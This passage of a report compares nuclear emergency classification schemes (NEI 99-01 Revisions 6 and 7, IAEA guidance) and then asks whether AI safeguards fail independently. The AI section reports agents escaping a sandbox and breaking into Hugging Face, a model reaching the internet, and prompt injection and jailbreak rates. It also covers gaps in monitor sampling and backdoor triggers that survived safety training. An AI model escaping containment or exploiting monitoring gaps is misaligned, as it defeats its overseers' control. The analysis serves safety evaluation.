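| Loss of feedwater or steam flow, with no cooling of the suppression pool and no shutdown cooling | Sound | Sound | Lost | Unusual Event |
| Small break in the coolant system | Sound | Lost | Sound | Alert |
| Small break, with the steam lines and main feedwater shut off | Sound | Lost | Sound | Alert |
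| Loss of main feedwater, and failure of three other systems that can add water at high pressure | Potentially lost | Lost | Sound | Site Area Emergency |
| Loss of offsite power, and failure of the same three systems | Potentially lost | Lost | Sound | Site Area Emergency |
| Medium break, and failure of high-pressure injection and core spray | Lost | Lost | Potentially lost | General Emergency |
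| Blackout of more than 10 hours, with flat batteries and no way to remove heat from the containment | Lost | Lost | Potentially lost | General Emergency |

Azarm and colleagues found that most accidents that challenge one barrier could also challenge another, and that it was hard to think of one that affects only a single barrier. This supports the objection that the barriers are not separate. It also helps the matrix, because a shared cause tends to affect the readings for several barriers and so raises the count. But the classification may then jump straight to a Site Area Emergency or a General Emergency. Azarm and colleagues expect earlier declarations, at the two lower classes, to come mostly from EALs outside the matrix. They would also prefer every General Emergency to follow a lower class, because a longer transition leaves more time to evacuate.

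Their clearest criticism is that the matrix treats a loss and a potential loss the same at the Site Area Emergency level. They compare two accidents that both begin with a loss of offsite power. In one, the three high-pressure systems fail, but the crew can still lower the pressure and use low-pressure pumps. The RCS barrier is lost and the cladding barrier is potentially lost. In the other, the low-pressure systems fail too, and both barriers are lost. Both count as Site Area Emergencies, although the chances of core damage and of a serious release are much higher in the second.

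The two General Emergencies in the table also involve the same barriers but develop at very different speeds. The blackout takes more than ten hours to become a General Emergency, while a medium pipe break with failed injection would uncover the core much sooner.

They also noticed that the 1992 thresholds did not explicitly use the combined limit on reactor pressure, pool level and pool temperature beyond which the suppression pool can no longer safely absorb the reactor's steam. Pool heating was important to risk in their model. NEI's sixth revision does count exceeding this limit as a potential loss of the containment.

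The study is weak evidence on whether the matrix works overall. Its stated goal was to confirm that risk rises with the emergency class, but the paper gives no probabilities for the individual cases, so readers cannot check how much the risk differs between classes. Neither the NRC staff nor the plant's owner had verified that the model matched the plant. The model also gave little direct information on timing, and the paper recommends better modelling of what crews can still do after core damage. The findings about shared causes and unequal risk are more reliable because they follow largely from the logic of the accidents.

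### Ranking action levels by the chance of core damage

Azarm and several of the same colleagues had already worked on a larger NRC study, *Risk Informing Emergency Preparedness Oversight*, published in January 2013. The study covers EALs for events such as power failures, failed shutdowns, lost control room alarms and toxic gas. These EALs use the same four classes as the barrier matrix, which the study does not cover, so it can still show whether a higher class generally means a more dangerous plant.

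The analysts used Level 1 models of Peach Bottom, a BWR, and of Surry and Sequoyah, both PWRs. For each EAL, they treated the starting event and the specified failures as certain, left everything else at its normal failure rate, and calculated the chance of core damage. An emergency director would also want to know this conditional core damage probability, which is the likelihood of core damage given what has already gone wrong.

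The probability generally rose with the class. The analysts then drew a range for each class and looked for EALs that fell outside it.

| Emergency class | Range for the chance of core damage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Below 1 in 100,000 | Loss of all offsite power at Peach Bottom: about 2 in a million |
| Alert | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Automatic shutdown fails but manual shutdown works, in a simple event at Peach Bottom: about 8 in 100 million |
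| Site Area Emergency | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | Loss of all vital battery power: above the range at all three plants |
| General Emergency | Above 1 in 10 | Prolonged station blackout: within the range at all three plants |

The analysts based these ranges mainly on the results themselves, so most EALs fit, as expected, and the outliers are more informative. At Peach Bottom, the failed automatic shutdown in the table leads to an Alert, but core damage is about 29 times less likely than after the loss of offsite power, which is only an Unusual Event. Toxic gas in a vital area also leads to an Alert, but in every case the analysts ran, the chance of core damage was below the upper limit for an Unusual Event. They suggested lowering the class for toxic gas or dropping the EAL.

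The more worrying errors are those that classify an accident too low. Loss of all vital direct current (DC) power, which batteries supply, was classified as a Site Area Emergency. The NRC analysts suggested that it might become a General Emergency after two hours. Their models probably exaggerate this danger, because they leave out much of what operators could do by hand, such as closing circuit breakers locally.

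They also questioned the Alert classification for a plant with only one source of emergency AC power left. Peach Bottom needs two diesel generators for a stable shutdown, so with only one it could be heading for core damage unless the crew restored another source within several hours.

The two PWRs show how far the danger can vary within a single EAL, for reasons that a count of barriers would not reflect. When most of the control room alarms fail, core damage is about 86 times more likely at Sequoyah than at Surry, although both probabilities are tiny. The model for Sequoyah includes the possibility that marine or other growth clogs the screens on its cooling water intake, which operators rely on alarms to notice. The model for Surry does not. Sequoyah can also borrow fewer backup systems from its second reactor.

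Core damage is only part of the danger, and the NRC report warns against setting the classes by probability alone. Losing offsite power may never lead to core damage, but it still strains the plant, which the report treats as enough for an Unusual Event. The report's results are better suited to finding misplaced EALs than to replacing the classes with a risk score.

### When the instruments lose power too

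The NRC analysts also found that none of the three plants had an EAL for the simultaneous loss of all AC and all DC power. AC power runs the large pumps, and DC power runs controls and instruments. The IAEA warns that losing DC power compromises the crew's ability to monitor and control the plant. Without recovery, the modeled probability of core damage at Peach Bottom was 1. The analysts concluded that losing all AC and DC power should be classified as a General Emergency.

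This kind of failure occurred at Fukushima Daiichi, where the tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies and, as NEI notes, the equipment that distributed power around the site. The loss of power threatened all three barriers by stopping the cooling that protected them, and also threatened the instruments that monitor them. A symptom-based scheme is most vulnerable in this situation, because the crew can lose the readings just when the barrier count is changing.

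A US crew applying NEI's sixth revision at a similar BWR in that situation would know at once that the power had failed but would learn much less about the barriers.

The water level in the reactor vessel is the main evidence for the condition of both the cladding and the RCS. If the level is unknown, NEI's rule would put the plant in a Site Area Emergency. That is a sensible default, but the crew would still not know when the core became uncovered, so they could not use the IAEA's rough figures to estimate the damage. By those figures, all the fuel tubes may have released the gas in their gaps once the core has been uncovered for more than 15 minutes. After more than half an hour, 10 to 50% of the core may have melted, and after more than an hour, all of it may have.

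The containment is harder still to assess, because without pressure, hydrogen and radiation readings the emergency director has to judge its state. The cladding would also have to go from potential loss to loss before the matrix gave a General Emergency. The crew could therefore reach a Site Area Emergency on missing information alone, but they would need judgement or portable instruments to reach a General Emergency, on which the protection of the public depends.

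Radiation readings outside the plant could show that material was escaping through or around the barriers, but only after the release had started. They would not necessarily show which barrier had failed first.

After the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered US plants to install reliable water level gauges in their spent fuel pools. According to NEI, each pool needs a main gauge and a backup with independent power supplies, a way to connect another source of power, and a display that staff can reach after a severe event. The order was a direct response to the observability problem, but it applies to the pools and not to the instruments for the three barriers. The pools at Fukushima had kept enough water to prevent fuel damage from the loss of cooling.

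### Blackout levels, dose levels and the last barrier

The barrier matrix is only one part of NEI's scheme, and other parts address some of these objections. The most important is a set of EALs for losing electrical power. Losing all offsite AC power for 15 minutes is an Unusual Event, being down to a single AC source for 15 minutes is an Alert, and losing all AC power for 15 minutes is a Site Area Emergency. If the blackout is likely to outlast the time the plant can cope without AC power, it becomes a General Emergency. The sixth revision also makes losing all AC and vital DC power for 15 minutes a General Emergency, which fills the gap the NRC analysts found.

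NEI says it placed the blackout this high because risk assessments showed that long blackouts contribute heavily to the chance of core damage at many plants, and because it wanted to give state and local officials as much time as possible. These EALs largely answer the common-cause objection for electrical power, because the crew can classify the shared cause itself from facts it can establish in a dark control room, without waiting for three separate barriers to show symptoms.

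Under the IAEA's guidance, the same event, a total loss of AC power, is at first only an Alert, the lowest of its four classes. It becomes a Site Area Emergency when the RCS also loses its integrity. The IAEA argues that a blackout does not cause a significant release unless it leads to a loss of coolant. NEI's approach gives earlier warning, while the IAEA's avoids mobilizing people for blackouts that the plant survives. Neither class follows from the barrier count alone, because both also depend on the judgement of the people who write the scheme.

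For shared causes other than loss of power, NEI relies on general descriptions of the emergency levels. A Site Area Emergency includes an event that may soon lead to the loss or potential loss of several barriers, and a General Emergency includes one that could defeat all three if nobody intervenes. These descriptions helped NEI's team write the EALs, but the NRC has not endorsed them, and a plant cannot use them to justify changing an EAL. A cause that nobody anticipated will usually be recognized through its effects on the barriers or through the emergency director's judgement.

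A count of barriers gives little indication of how much radioactive material is escaping. The dose-based EALs address this different part of the objection with thresholds for the dose to people at or beyond the site boundary. The thresholds are 1% of the EPA guide value (10 millirem) for an Alert, 10% (100 millirem) for a Site Area Emergency and 100% (1,000 millirem) for a General Emergency.

The dose thresholds deliberately overlap with the matrix, which makes them a good safeguard against a wrong count but less useful as an early warning. NEI expects an accident to exceed these thresholds when one or more barriers are lost, or shortly afterwards. A crew can project a dose before the release begins, but the projection requires an estimate of the source term, which is hard to make when the instruments are not working.

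NEI's third reply is that it does not rely on an intact containment after severe core damage. The class rule alone does not ensure this, because losing the cladding and the RCS gives only a Site Area Emergency. The class rises further only when the plant also meets a threshold that treats severe core damage as a potential loss of the containment.

Under the IAEA's simpler rule, loss of the fuel barrier and the RCS is a General Emergency, whether or not the containment is also lost. The IAEA reasons that authorities should begin protective actions before a significant release, and that the state of the containment mainly affects how fast and how large that release will be. The classification therefore doesn't depend on the containment, which is the hardest barrier to assess. However, authorities would sometimes evacuate people during an accident in which the containment holds.

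None of these replies solves the problem that accidents in the same class in the middle of the scale can differ in danger. A plant with one lost barrier and one potentially lost barrier can receive the same class as a plant that has lost both and has no working pumps. Separate weights for each combination might track the danger better, but they would differ from plant to plant, as Surry and Sequoyah show, and the crew has only 15 minutes to classify the event.

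The count also largely leaves out how fast an accident is developing. This matters because the IAEA allows around ten hours for authorities to complete an evacuation, while an uncovered core can melt in about one hour. Its guidance therefore treats the class as a starting point and has specialists make a separate forecast. If one emergency cooling pump is keeping up with a leak, they ask whether the pump's bearings are heating up and how long the water in its tank will last. After a blackout, they ask how long the diesel generators and batteries can run. The forecast can justify a higher class before the plant reaches the threshold for it, but once a General Emergency is in force, the authorities should not wait for a forecast before protecting the public.

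## What Revision 7 changed, and where the scheme stands in 2026

NEI published Revision 7 in September 2024, almost twelve years after Revision 6. It kept the rule that turns barrier states into an emergency class, so a loss and a potential loss still count the same in the middle of the scale. It changed the thresholds, mostly where crews had found them misleading, hard to read or inconsistent with their procedures. NEI (2024) gives the old wording, the new wording and a reason for each change. The main changes to the barrier matrix are below, in shortened form.

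| Barrier and state | Reactor | Revision 6 | Revision 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cladding lost | Both | Coolant activity above 300 microcuries per gram | Coolant activity that corresponds to more than 2% cladding failure |
| Cladding lost | BWR | Procedures require containment flooding | Procedures require entry into the severe accident guidelines |
| Cladding lost | PWR | No water-level threshold | Water at or below a set level for a set time, with no injection |
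| Cladding potentially lost | PWR | Water below a set level | Water at or below a set level for more than 15 minutes, with no injection |
| RCS lost | BWR | High containment radiation | High containment radiation and a rising sump level |
| RCS lost | PWR | High containment radiation | High containment radiation and an uncontrolled fall in pressurizer level |
| RCS lost | PWR | Leak that requires emergency core cooling | Loss of subcooling |
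| RCS potentially lost | PWR | Leak that requires a standby charging pump | Leak that requires emergency core cooling |
| Containment potentially lost | BWR | Procedures require containment flooding | Crew cannot determine that core debris will stay in the reactor vessel |
| Containment potentially lost | PWR | High pressure with too little cooling equipment running for 15 minutes | The same, but only at plants with an ice condenser |
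| All three barriers | Both | A row for "Other Indications" | No such row |

### High radiation without a leak

In Revision 6, a high reading on the containment radiation monitor was enough to count the RCS as lost. But if the fuel is damaged, the coolant in nearby pipes may be radioactive enough to push the reading past the threshold even when nothing has leaked.

Young (2024), in *NEI responses to the NRC staff comments on NEI 99-01, Revision 7*, reports that this confused crews in drills and exercises. Every operating instrument showed a sound coolant system, yet the matrix required the crew to count it as lost. An earlier draft of Revision 7 had removed the monitor from all three barriers. After the NRC staff objected, NEI agreed to restore it for the cladding and the containment, but still wanted to leave it out of the RCS column. Young argued that operators already have reliable instruments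 for detecting leaks and know them well.

The final version keeps the monitor for the RCS and adds a second condition. In a BWR, water must also be rising in the containment sump, the pit where leaked water collects. In a PWR, the pressurizer level must also be falling uncontrollably. Neither level measurement detects radiation, so radiation from the pipes cannot meet both the monitor condition and the added one.

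The set-points at Arkansas Nuclear One's Unit 1 show the effect. Suppose the fuel is damaged, the RCS is intact and the monitor reads 1,000 roentgens per hour. Under Revision 6, the cladding and the RCS both count as lost, which is a Site Area Emergency. Under Revision 7, only the cladding counts as lost, which is an Alert. At 11,000 roentgens per hour, the class would be a General Emergency under Revision 6 but a Site Area Emergency under Revision 7, because the monitor can no longer take a plant to a General Emergency on its own.

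Adding a second condition reduces false alarms but makes a real leak easier to miss. Suppose each of two instruments gives a false alarm in 5% of cases without a leak and misses 5% of real leaks, independently of the other. If both must indicate a leak, false alarms fall to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, while missed leaks rise to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. If either is enough, false alarms rise to 9.75% and missed leaks fall to 0.25%. A leak missed by this threshold could still meet another in the RCS column, so NEI could make this one stricter with less risk.

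### Measuring fuel damage in percent

NEI changed the basis of the coolant activity threshold because most plants' tools for assessing core damage give results as a percentage of failed cladding. It chose 2% because that is the lower end of the damage range corresponding to 300 microcuries per gram. The radiation monitor's threshold for lost cladding now has the same basis.

The change, which NEI presents as standardization, could also make the threshold more sensitive. By McKenna and Glitter's figures, failure of 2% of the cladding would bring PWR coolant to about 136 microcuries of iodine-131 per gram, less than half the old value of 300. A plant that changed its basis might therefore count the cladding as lost earlier in the same accident. NEI also lets plants keep the old value, so two plants could classify the same coolant differently.

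NEI added a warning for the monitor that the true damage may be higher or lower than the calculation assumes. Besides radiation from pipes, the reasons Young lists include the effect of sprays on the reading, fission products settling on surfaces, and leaks from the containment.

### Water level as a second source of evidence

For a PWR, NEI added water level as an indication that the cladding is lost, alongside the core-exit thermocouples. Either indication is enough, so a crew that distrusts its thermocouples, as the staff at Three Mile Island did, can still act on the water level.

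The new threshold is met when the water has been at or below a set level for a set time and no water is being added. Plants choose the level and the time to suit their design. At reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, the crew can use the level in the hot leg, the pipe that takes hot coolant out of the reactor vessel, and the time is 60 minutes. Potential loss works the same way, with a time of 15 minutes.

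NEI explains that gauges designed by Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering do not cover the full height of the core. The time limits presumably make up for this, since water that nobody replaces will keep boiling away after its level falls below the gauge's range.

The added time makes these thresholds slow, because the cladding of an uncovered core could begin to fail in about 15 minutes. The thermocouples may therefore give the first warning, with water level as the backup. The delay does little harm while the thermocouples work, because meeting one threshold is enough.

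### Keeping up with operating procedures

In Revision 6, the need to flood a BWR's containment was a threshold that counted against both the cladding and the containment. The BWR owners' group then changed the guidelines that plants base their procedures on, so NEI needed new thresholds to match.

Revision 7 replaced the shared threshold with two separate ones. The cladding now counts as lost when the crew has to enter the severe accident guidelines, which take over when normal emergency procedures are no longer enough. The containment counts as potentially lost when, in NEI's words, "it cannot be determined that core debris will be retained" in the reactor vessel. A plant that has lost its RCS and cladding barriers can therefore remain in a Site Area Emergency while the crew has good reason to think the vessel will retain the debris.

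Under this wording, the containment counts as potentially lost if the crew lacks the readings to show that the debris will stay in the vessel. This could help in a blackout like the one at Fukushima, where missing readings alone would have left a crew using Revision 6 at a Site Area Emergency. Under Revision 7, the crew must still establish that the cladding is lost before the matrix gives a General Emergency.

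NEI also corrected the terms for hydrogen. Revision 6 referred to an "explosive" mixture, but the procedures apply to any mixture that can burn. The PWR threshold now uses "flammable" and the BWR threshold "deflagration", the technical term for this kind of burning.

Because NEI takes many thresholds from the procedures, a change to the procedures can make the classification scheme out of date. Young (2026), in *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question*, raises a new case outside the barrier matrix, that of a BWR that fails to shut down. Revision 7 treats core cooling as inadequate if the crew cannot keep the water above a minimum level. According to the owners' guidelines, enough steam flowing through the core can keep the cladding below 1,500°F (816°C) even when the water is lower. Young proposes that the crew count cooling as inadequate only if both the water level and the steam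 flow are too low. As of 10 June 2026, the NRC had not yet answered.

### Leaks and pressure in a PWR

NEI raised the main leak thresholds for a PWR's reactor coolant system (RCS) by one step. A leak that requires emergency core cooling used to count as loss of the RCS and now counts as potential loss. For a leak to count as loss, the coolant must have no subcooling left, which is the margin by which it is cooler than its boiling point at the current pressure. Without that margin, the available pumps cannot maintain the pressure and the amount of water against the leak.

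Revision 7 makes the largest practical difference for smaller leaks. Under Revision 6, a leak that required only a standby charging pump was an Alert, or a Site Area Emergency if it passed through a steam generator that was open to the outside. Such a leak no longer counts in the barrier matrix. NEI says the new threshold for potential loss better fits the level of risk that an Alert is meant to indicate.

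The change should matter less near the top of the scale, where the rule requires two actual losses. Coolant at the core exit cannot be subcooled when the steam there is superheated, so when the thermocouples show that the cladding is lost, subcooling will normally have been lost too.

NEI also spelled out that a leak through an open steam generator, or into another building, counts as loss of containment only if the same leak challenges the RCS. This had always been the intention.

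NEI restricted one containment pressure threshold to plants with an ice condenser, which uses stored ice to condense steam. Ice condenser containments are designed for only about 12 to 15 psi above normal air pressure, compared with at least 45 psi for large-volume containments, so they depend much more on cooling equipment to prevent early failure.

Arkansas Nuclear One has a design pressure of about 59 psi above normal, which puts it in the large-volume group. Entergy's table for the plant counts the containment as potentially lost at a much lower pressure if too little cooling equipment is running. Revision 7 would remove that threshold, and the crew would normally wait until the containment reached its design pressure. NEI considers this better timing for a General Emergency. Waiting avoids an early evacuation when the containment can probably withstand the pressure, but it gives less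 warning if the pressure keeps rising.

NEI also wanted a loss of heat removal through the steam generators to count against only the RCS. Counting it against the cladding as well leads to a Site Area Emergency. Young argued that operators can still cool the core another way, and warned that an unnecessary Site Area Emergency could lead some local authorities to take protective actions that carry their own risks. The NRC staff asked for a clearer justification, and the final version retains the threshold for both barriers.

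### Fewer minor emergencies

NEI deleted the "Other Indications" row because plants seldom used it. Any readily available indicator of a barrier's condition already appears elsewhere in a plant's table. The table still has a separate row for the emergency director's judgement, so a crew can still use evidence that nobody listed in advance.

Outside the matrix, NEI removed several Unusual Events that it considered too minor to activate an emergency plan. One was a radioactive release above twice the plant's normal limits for an hour. Another was having only one AC power source left in a cold plant, which usually has plenty of water and a large staff on site for maintenance. NEI also downgraded high radiation that blocks access to important equipment from an Alert to an Unusual Event.

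Other changes deal with thresholds that crews could not assess reliably or in time. NEI dropped an Alert based on samples of contaminated water leaving the site, because collecting and analysing them could take hours. In a cold PWR, some temporary gauges could not measure the low water level that was supposed to indicate a threat to cooling. The new EAL applies when falling water causes cooling flow to be lost for more than 30 minutes, which operators can see in the control room.

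A similar dispute concerned radiation monitors on the plant's exhausts. Their thresholds assume a particular mix of fission products and weather, so a later dose calculation with actual data may give a different emergency class. Young wanted to limit the use of these thresholds because two conflicting declarations in quick succession could confuse local officials. NEI kept them at the NRC staff's request, but tells crews not to use them once a dose result based on actual conditions is available.

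Two deletions affect the parts of the scheme that cover shared causes. NEI removed the general descriptions of each emergency class that had helped its team write the EALs. It also removed the time a plant can cope without AC power as a criterion for a General Emergency in a blackout.

### NRC endorsement and use by plants

The NRC endorsed Revision 7 in September 2025 as a way to develop an EAL scheme. Its regulatory guide, *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025), lists no exceptions and took effect on 25 September, according to the official notice of its publication, *Regulatory Guide* (2025). NRC staff had a draft of Revision 7 by May 2021 (NEI, 2021), so the review took more than four years.

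Endorsement does not require plants to adopt Revision 7. A plant that wants to convert its scheme applies for a licence amendment, and some were already preparing applications in April 2024. The latest dated evidence on adoption is Young's document of 10 June 2026, which provides for plants that have implemented Revision 7 and plants that still intend to apply. It names no plants, so it does not establish which, if any, have completed the change.

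Under the NRC's *Emergency Action Level and Emergency Plan Changes* (2026), in effect since 1 July 2026, inspectors review changes to EALs and emergency plans every two years. They check that plants have not made their emergency plans less effective.

A broader rule change could eventually affect the scheme. On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed 17 measures under Executive Order 14300, as Power Magazine reports. According to the NRC, the measures would make performance-based emergency planning available to all types of reactor. This approach gives a plant more freedom in how it prepares but requires it to demonstrate that its response works. In February, NEI (2026) had already asked the NRC to endorse NEI's guidance for such planning.

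The proposal does not bind any plant until the NRC adopts a final rule, and its announced aims do not require plants to abandon the barrier matrix. The 2025 guide is still based on the requirement for a standard classification scheme. A plant that later chose performance-based planning might be freer to depart from NEI's version, depending on the final rule.

NEI has separate guidance for passive reactors, which rely much less on pumps and external power for emergency cooling. NEI's *Methodology for Development of Emergency Action Levels* (2009), known as NEI 07-01, covers two designs, the AP1000 (a PWR) and the ESBWR (a BWR). It keeps the matrix format and still bases the emergency class on combinations of challenged barriers or safety functions. NEI and the reactor vendors started from Revision 5, dropped conditions that did not apply to these designs and added others. Many instrument values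 remain blank because they depend on site details. The NRC endorsed NEI 07-01 in August 2009 and still refers to that endorsement in its 2025 guide.

### The IAEA's 2024 alternative

The IAEA's July 2024 guidance, which replaced a 1997 manual, classifies emergencies using four groups of EALs: radiation and dose levels; fission product barriers; safety systems and equipment; and conventional emergencies, natural events and security events. NEI's scheme covers mostly the same conditions, and the two differ more in how they classify them.

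A long blackout shows the difference. The NEI column below applies Revision 6's rule to the loss of AC power and the barrier matrix to the later stages.

| Stage of the accident | NEI | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| All AC power has been lost for 15 minutes, but the barriers are sound | Site Area Emergency | Alert |
| The RCS loses its integrity | Site Area Emergency | Site Area Emergency |
| The fuel barrier is also lost | Site Area Emergency, or General Emergency if the containment is at least potentially lost | General Emergency |

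NEI's scheme gives the stronger warning at the start, but a plant using the IAEA's scheme could declare a General Emergency sooner. If the core melted while the containment readings were missing, NEI's scheme could delay evacuation when people most needed to leave.

The IAEA's document is expert guidance and does not represent a consensus of its member states. Its numerical values are based on a reactor that was at full power when the emergency began, and the IAEA warns that they may be too conservative for a plant that was already shut down.

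## Whether AI safeguards fail separately

The barrier matrix relies on two properties of a reactor's barriers: a crew can assess each barrier on its own, and each one can hold back fission products after another has failed. A similar table for AI would need safeguards that have these properties at least roughly.

### The layers that developers rely on

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published guidelines in September 2026 for training its most capable ("frontier") models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any such training run continues, ideally a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument about risk. It takes the idea from other safety-critical industries, but warns that a safety case for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as one for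 aviation or nuclear power, because each gain in capability brings new complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three technical layers in the guidelines: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training teaches a model to act as its developer intends. Containment restricts what the model can reach, using network limits, permissions and isolated environments called sandboxes. Monitoring looks for harmful behaviour while the model works.

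The guidelines do not apply to models in everyday use. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says that alignment and system-level controls become increasingly important as models gain broader access. Models in everyday use need two more safeguards. One is filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests and answers. The other is security for the model, since a thief could run a copy without the developer's filters or monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released in September, mentions encryption and access controls for saved copies of the model.

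Other developers use a similar mix. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic. It groups their measures into information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. Accountability practices have no direct equivalent among OpenAI's technical layers and are closer to the NRC's oversight of a plant than to a barrier inside it.

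### Misuse and unauthorized action

These safeguards address two threats. A person may misuse a model, for example to plan a cyberattack, or the model may act outside its authority without being asked to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both threats, including cyber offence, harmful manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control. The same safeguard can serve a different function against each threat.

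| AI safeguard | When a person misuses the model | When the model acts outside its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The model refuses harmful requests. | The model keeps to its task and asks before going further. |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Filters block harmful requests and answers. | Filters may block a dangerous output, but there may be no harmful request to catch. |
| Monitoring of actions and reasoning | Reviewers find harmful patterns of use. | Reviewers find unauthorized actions and can stop them. |
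| AI containment | Limits on tools and permissions restrict what a person can do through the model. | Sandboxes, network limits and permissions restrict what the model can reach. |
| Security of the model | Encryption and access controls prevent the theft of a copy. | The same controls make it harder for the model to copy or alter itself. |

Unauthorized action by an AI model resembles a reactor accident more closely than misuse does. The danger starts inside the model and has to get past its trained behaviour, then monitoring and AI containment, much as fission products move outward from the fuel. With misuse, the harmful request comes from outside and meets the input filter first. Theft of the model bypasses safeguards in either case.

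A single test result can therefore mean different things for the two threats. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, shows that the trained behaviour has failed as a safeguard against misuse, but it is only weak evidence about whether the model would exceed its authority while doing ordinary work.

Some attacks combine both threats. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, and the model may then act against its user's wishes. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, but about two in every thousand attacks would still succeed.

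### The case for several layers

That remaining failure rate is the simplest argument for using more than one layer. OpenAI argues, much as NEI does for reactors, that if one layer fails, the others help prevent harm, limit the consequences or raise an alert. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers typically combine measures rather than relying on any single approach.

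A test of OpenAI's monitoring offers some evidence that a later layer can catch an earlier one's failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

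A replay is an easy test in one respect, because OpenAI built the new system after learning what had gone wrong. A live case in September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither includes the number of events the system missed.

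OpenAI had done a smaller replay when it added monitoring to long-running sessions with another model. The monitor caught considerably more unwanted actions than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low severity.

Layers also require money and computing power, which is a reason to ask how much protection each additional layer provides. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

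### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the benefit of multiple layers of protection depends on whether they fail under the same conditions. This is also true of a reactor's three barriers, because a shared cause of failure can remove most of the benefit of having more than one.

They assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. The table shows their assessments for four of the techniques. Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and AI feedback replaces many of those ratings with another model's. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

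| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong training | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| The model learns early to feign good behaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | Holds |
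| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The first three techniques share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai explain that all three build on the same standard training process and depend on judging an answer being easier than producing it. A developer that used all three would have much less protection than three independent techniques would give. Representation engineering has a different pattern of weaknesses, so it might add more protection than a second or third technique from this group, even if it were less reliable on its own.

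These assessments are theoretical. Dung and Mai call them "highly exploratory" and did not measure how often any technique fails. They do cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to misbehave only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. Training with human feedback, training on good examples and training against attacks did not remove the behaviour, even in combination.

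Dung and Mai also set aside monitoring and other outside controls, which they suggest could be valuable additions because they work so differently. Their analysis therefore gives a strong reason not to count several training methods as separate barriers, but it does not establish whether trained behaviour and AI containment tend to fail together.

### Measuring the overlap between filters

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports how much defences against jailbreaks overlap. The researchers combined seven safeguards into one stack and tested them on the same 800 attack prompts. They also compared each safeguard's results with those of the same model without any defence. A correlation close to 1 between the two sets of results means the safeguard hardly changed which attacks succeed.

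One of the models they tested was Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023. Two of the seven safeguards gave very different results on it.

| Safeguard | Attack prompts blocked, of 800 | Correlation with the undefended model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the model's internal activity | 514 | 0.965 |
| Check for unusual text | 295 | 0.520 |

Choosing between the probe and the text check by how many attacks each blocked would have led to the wrong choice. The probe blocked almost two thirds of the attacks but added very little protection, because Llama-2 would have resisted most of those attacks anyway. The text check blocked far fewer, but some of those would otherwise have succeeded.

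A safeguard can pass its own test and still not count as a second barrier in a barrier matrix. This is less of a problem for nuclear engineers because the containment surrounds the reactor coolant system and can hold back whatever leaks from it. To show that a filter can likewise stop what the model lets through, a developer has to test it on requests that the model fails to refuse.

The safeguards also behaved differently together than they did alone. On the study's main model, 60% of the harmless requests were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each ran alone. If the refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 80.8%, so the safeguards tended to refuse the same requests. When all seven ran together, they refused 83%. These included requests that no single safeguard had refused, which nobody could have predicted from separate tests.

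The Llama-2 results do not give a correlation that applies to a 2026 frontier model, because Llama-2 is old and unusually cautious. It refused half of one set of harmless requests even with no defence added. The study also covers only jailbreaks, so it does not show how often monitoring and AI containment fail together when a model exceeds its authority.

Stages within a layer can also depend on each other. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes four stages in OpenAI's monitoring: probes of the model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and further steps. For most activity, the reviewer receives only what the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest, so a harmful action that the probes miss has about a 1 in 20 chance of being checked at a later stage. OpenAI removes this weakness where it considers the risk highest by sending its frontier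 reinforcement learning runs and its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, directly to the reviewer.

### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, can show what a model intends before it acts, so monitors check it along with the model's actions.

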